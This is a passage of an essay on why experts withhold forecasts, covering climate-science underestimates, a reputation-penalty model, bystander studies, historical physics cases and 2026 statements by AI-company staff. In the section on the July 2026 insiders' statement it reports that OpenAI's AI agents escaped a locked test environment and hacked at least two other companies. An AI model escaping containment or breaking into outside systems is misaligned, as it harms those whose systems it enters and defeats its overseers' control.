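The best evidence of reticence comes from climate science, where researchers have made public forecasts for decades. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, described the problem in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). In a court case about car emissions, a lawyer for the manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't name one, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned when he talked and wrote to them.

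The climate scientist James Hansen suspected that caution was better for a scientist's career. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed to have more authority afterwards, and more success in getting grants. After Hansen's own 1981 paper on warming, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. At a conference in the late 1980s, participants told a reporter that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably under way. It bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

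The conference remarks are the most useful part of this evidence, because they let us compare what the same people said in public and in private. But the participants were anonymous, and Hansen was hardly neutral. He admitted that he couldn't prove scientists were being reticent.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for the effect in forecasts. They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later measurements, and interviewed scientists who had worked on official assessments. In 2001 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Brysse and colleagues found several underestimates like this and few overestimates. They call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

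Their argument depends on the direction of the errors. Scientists who merely feared being wrong would stay close to the consensus, and their errors would fall on both sides of the truth. Errors that are mostly underestimates suggest that scientists fear overestimating more than underestimating.

An episode in 1992 shows why experts might decline to say. NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared that year, though one did in 2011. At the time, newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

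When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, new observations showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than computer models could explain. The panel considered publishing rough estimates from simpler methods, or calling its figures a probable minimum. Instead, it left out any future speeding-up of the ice flow and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said they had "dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer.

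That was an honest reason, but the resulting number was misleading. If authors leave out an effect that is likely to raise sea level because they can't measure it, their total will probably be too low. The report explained the omission, but newspapers still said the forecast had fallen.

Hansen's alternative shows the opposite danger. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to the sea in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every ten years. By 2095 the total would be

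1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 centimetres,

or about 5 metres. If the amount doubled every 20 years instead, the total would be about half a metre. Hansen said he couldn't prove his doubling time, though he was confident that it gave a better estimate than a straight line. Researchers replying on the climate blog RealClimate (2008) agreed that very fast rises deserved thought, but objected to presenting an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. So far, the ice sheets don't seem to have doubled their losses from one decade to the next.

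Other climate scientists dispute that their field underestimates climate change. Reviewers for the fact-checking site Science Feedback, in *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, point out that the world has warmed about as fast as scientists projected. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected slightly faster warming than has happened. The reviewers accept that ice melted sooner than expected, but say this was because scientists knew little about it. They were answering a 2019 newspaper article that made a stronger claim than Brysse and colleagues, who also found that temperature forecasts had mostly been sound. Still, the objection narrows the case for "least drama" a good deal, to sea level, ice and a few other effects. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite also use the same data.

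In AI, the same norm could discourage forecasts in either direction. Researchers risk sounding like Simon in 1965 if they say AGI is near, or like Dreyfus if they say it will never come.

### What a wrong call costs

A simple model shows how unequal penalties produce silence. Suppose an expert can say "yes, this technology will reach the goal", say "no, it won't", or keep quiet. A right call earns 1 point of reputation, a wrong one costs 4, and silence costs nothing. If the expert thinks the probability of success is *p*, saying yes earns on average

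*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4,

which is above zero only when *p* is more than 80 per cent. By the same reasoning, saying no pays only when *p* is below 20 per cent. Silence therefore suggests a probability somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. Other penalties give other ranges:

| Cost of a wrong call | How sure an expert must be to speak | Range in which the expert keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
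| 1 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 67% | 33% to 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% to 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% to 90% |

This silence distorts what the public hears. Suppose 100 experts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. With a penalty of 4, about 20 say yes, 20 say no and 60 say nothing, so the field looks more divided than it is.

The distortion is worse if one mistake carries a larger penalty than the other. Suppose the penalty is 9 for a false "yes", because it looks like hype, and only 1 for a false "no". About 50 experts now say no, ten say yes and 40 are silent. The public hears five sceptics for every optimist, although the experts' average probability is still 50 per cent. An expert's silence here suggests that they put the probability between 50 and 90 per cent.

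Nobody has measured these penalties in AI, and for famous people they look small. Simon won a Nobel Prize 13 years after making his forecast for 1985. Nobody could check that forecast yet, but his ten-year chess forecast had failed well before then. Hinton won one eight years after telling people to stop training radiologists. A junior researcher may have more to lose. The model also includes only yes and no answers. An expert who thinks the probability is 60 per cent could say so, although listeners may well hear that as a yes and complain later.

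Another weakness is that people may be silent because they have no opinion or because nobody asked them. The 20-to-80 range applies only to those who have a judgement and are deciding whether to give it.

The model predicts that fewer experts will stay silent if silence also carries a penalty. An expert who is exactly 50 per cent sure expects to lose 1.5 points by guessing, which is the most any expert can expect to lose. Once the penalty for silence exceeds 1.5 points, every expert in the model speaks.

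### Smoke in a waiting room

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued that people hesitate to say AGI may be near because they don't know whether others will think them foolish. He argued that they mistake this discomfort for uncertainty about the facts.

He started from an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it. According to the experimenters' account, which Alex (2008) quotes in *The Smoke-Filled Room*, the other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

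In a further version, three real students sat together. If each had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in

1 − 0.25³ = 98 per cent

of the groups. Somebody did so in three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student looked calm while checking how the others were reacting, and so reassured them. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. For AGI, he predicted, there would be no such alarm before the thing itself, because every earlier sign would be open to argument.

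The groups were small, so one report out of ten is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 45 per cent, though even 45 per cent is well below the rate for students alone. Later studies mostly found the same tendency. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 analysis in which people were more likely to help when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent helped when alone, compared with less than 53 per cent in groups.

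But the presence of others doesn't always discourage people from acting. In a later experiment that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, women were more willing to intervene in an attack when they were with other women, and less willing when they were with men. So the effect depends on who the onlookers are and whether they feel they belong together.

AI researchers are also in a different position from the students. They have years to think, they can read each other's papers, and many have said publicly that AGI is near. If fear of looking foolish were holding back forecasts of early AGI, researchers should give earlier dates in surveys than in public. AI Impacts found the opposite in its older data, with survey dates about a decade later than public ones. This doesn't fit Yudkowsky's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the people who speak in public aren't a random sample.

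His own evidence was an exchange at a conference, where several well-known researchers on a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, using a robot, and the other said scoring high on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models passed 90 per cent on Winograd schemas in 2019, so that forecast seems to have held, but only by months.

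Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real model behind its talk of decades, which may be too harsh. An expert can have good reasons to think a goal is distant without knowing which small steps will come first, just as Farmer's methods can forecast the cost of solar power in ten years but not next year's surprises. But the question is still a good one, because an expert's answer could soon be proved wrong.

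### The Wright brothers and the physicists

Yudkowsky also used three historical cases to show that even people about to succeed may think success is decades away. The original accounts of each case differ slightly from his.

In a speech in France in 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. He had made the remark after a summer in which their glider produced far less lift than they had expected from the published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured lift for themselves, and their 1902 glider worked. The forecast was reasonable when he made it but outdated within months. Wilbur told his audience that the mistake had made him distrust himself and avoid predictions ever since.

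Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was talking about firing particles at atoms one at a time, which uses far more energy than it releases. Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right that his method wasn't on a path to useful power, but he was wrong to speak as if no other method could exist. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method, a chain reaction in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more.

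The Fermi story comes from Szilard's recollections. Early in 1939, just after the news of fission, Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the chain reaction seriously. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Within about two months, Fermi's and Szilard's groups had both shown by experiment that fission releases neutrons. Fermi ran the first working reactor in December 1942.

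Yudkowsky reports this as 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is the same, but Fermi had given a one-in-ten chance of an enormous event, before anyone had made the key measurement. That is quite a good forecast. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. (Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the citation.)

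These cases prove that leading experts can misjudge a breakthrough that is only a few years away. They can't show how often it happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for their endings. Suppose experts say "decades away" 90 per cent of the time when a breakthrough really is decades away, and 30 per cent of the time when it is less than five years away. Someone who starts with a 20 per cent chance that it will come within five years should then lower that to

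(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 8 per cent.

The experts' opinion is still useful in this example, even though many of their statements would be embarrassing to quote. To find the real percentages, a historian would have to collect forecasts for many technologies, including those that never arrived. Fusion researchers, for example, correctly said several decades ago that fusion power was decades away.

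Physicists also made better forecasts once they understood the path. In 1941 a British committee estimated that the material for an atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The bomb wasn't ready until 1945, so the estimate was off by less than two years, even though no one had built such a weapon before.

### Employers, contracts and shares

Some experts keep quiet because they could lose their jobs or savings if they spoke. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. The following month, former staff wrote in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's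 *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

Ordinary confidentiality may matter more than threats. An employee who expects AGI soon because of an unpublished result can't explain the reason without revealing the result. The public then hears mostly from people who know less, because the best-informed people are the least able to give evidence.

This explanation doesn't cover everyone, since many professors have no such contract and still won't give a verdict. Employees also speak up when they care enough. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people publicly urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. They could do that without revealing any secrets, but a detailed judgement about the path to AGI might reveal some.

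Financial interest can also encourage people to speak. Employees whose shares rise when investors expect AGI have a reason to say it is coming, so financial interest explains silence about risks and setbacks better than silence about progress.

### Ranges and scenarios

Institutions can avoid a verdict more formally, by listing several possible outcomes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts worked on, says AI progress could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate by 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for the same period, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up.

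Groups that advise many governments have good reasons to write reports this way. They have to produce something all those governments can accept, and a single forecast would invite disputes over the number. Scenarios also direct attention to plans that would work in several futures. *Merchants of Certainty*, an Asterisk essay on climate, similarly argues that people don't need to know exactly how dangerous warming will be before they act, because the risk is reason enough.

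But a government still has to decide how much to spend. Suppose a precaution costs 10 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 100 billion if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10 per cent, and the government can't tell from a list of plausible scenarios whether it is. Someone who reads four scenarios without probabilities may treat them as equally likely, or pick the most comfortable one. And a set of scenarios that covers everything from stalling to acceleration can't turn out to be wrong, so nobody learns from checking it in 2030.

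A report that needs consensus can still give probabilities. The IPCC has governments approve its summaries line by line, and it uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66 per cent. DARPA, which answers to one government, said that a useful quantum computer is "more likely than not" by 2033. An AI report could use similar terms to state the probability of each scenario, and record how much its experts disagreed.

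### The insiders who spoke in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there was a real risk of AI developing faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

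A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Under the penalty model, the breach raised the penalty for silence, and signing with a thousand colleagues lowered the penalty for speaking. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees had little to fear from signing. This also fits Yudkowsky's account of why people wait for one another.

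CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a call to slow AI down, but the signers asked only for the means to do so later. They gave no date or probability, and they didn't mention AGI. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that studies the dangers of AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security problems to human extinction. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose, but thinks this was right because it let more people sign. As a result, nobody can tell from a signature what the signer expects to happen.

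Zvi also quotes a count of signatures by company, made on the day of publication with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Roughly 96 per cent of the three companies' staff had not signed. Some will have disagreed with the statement, but others may not have seen it or may do work unrelated to research, so they can't all be counted as opponents.

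In their September paper, Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, went further than the July statement. They wrote that AI is "on track" to take over most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI research and development in the next few years. This is close to a path claim, and the goal is easier to recognise than AGI. They then asked whether such automation could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so fast that years of progress take months or less.

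The answer depends heavily on what the paper calls the returns to research effort, or *r*. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra workers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1. The paper cites central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

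Chan and colleagues hedge nearly every step of this argument. They say the estimates of *r* are uncertain and depend on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back progress. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as three-month training runs would matter, and no data on which research tasks will resist automation. Their forecast that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months rests on "some tentative extrapolations". They never give an overall probability of an intelligence explosion.

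Most of these hedges identify a particular gap and the data that would fill it. The paper recommends that governments require companies to report those data. Some of its authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic, which gives them better information and a stake in the subject. Others write far more boldly. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list the September paper as a working paper and include a November update from the AI Futures Project, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

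### Telling abstention from evasion

An expert with good reasons to withhold a verdict can still help listeners by saying what is unknown, giving a range or a probability, and naming what would change the answer.

| Who | What is unknown? | Range or probability? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi on a chain reaction, 1939 | Whether fission releases neutrons | 10% | Measuring the neutrons |
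| The IPCC on faster ice flow, 2007 | How the ice will respond to warming | None for this part | Better models of ice flow |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | How much automation will speed up AI | None | Not stated |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Four possible brakes on progress | Only for parts of the argument | Data held by AI companies |

Fermi did best, although the event he thought unlikely happened. Anyone who heard him knew how seriously to take the idea and which experiment to wait for. The IPCC had good grounds for abstaining on ice flow, but it could have made its partial total harder to mistake for a complete one. The July signers were asking for a policy, so they shouldn't be judged too harshly for not making a forecast.

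An expert bound by a contract can say so, which at least tells listeners not to read the silence as doubt. Someone who says only that "the future is uncertain" may be hiding a view or may not have one. Yudkowsky's question to the panel helps show which. An expert who has thought about the path to AGI should be able to name something that AI probably won't do in the next two years, and say what it would mean if AI did it.
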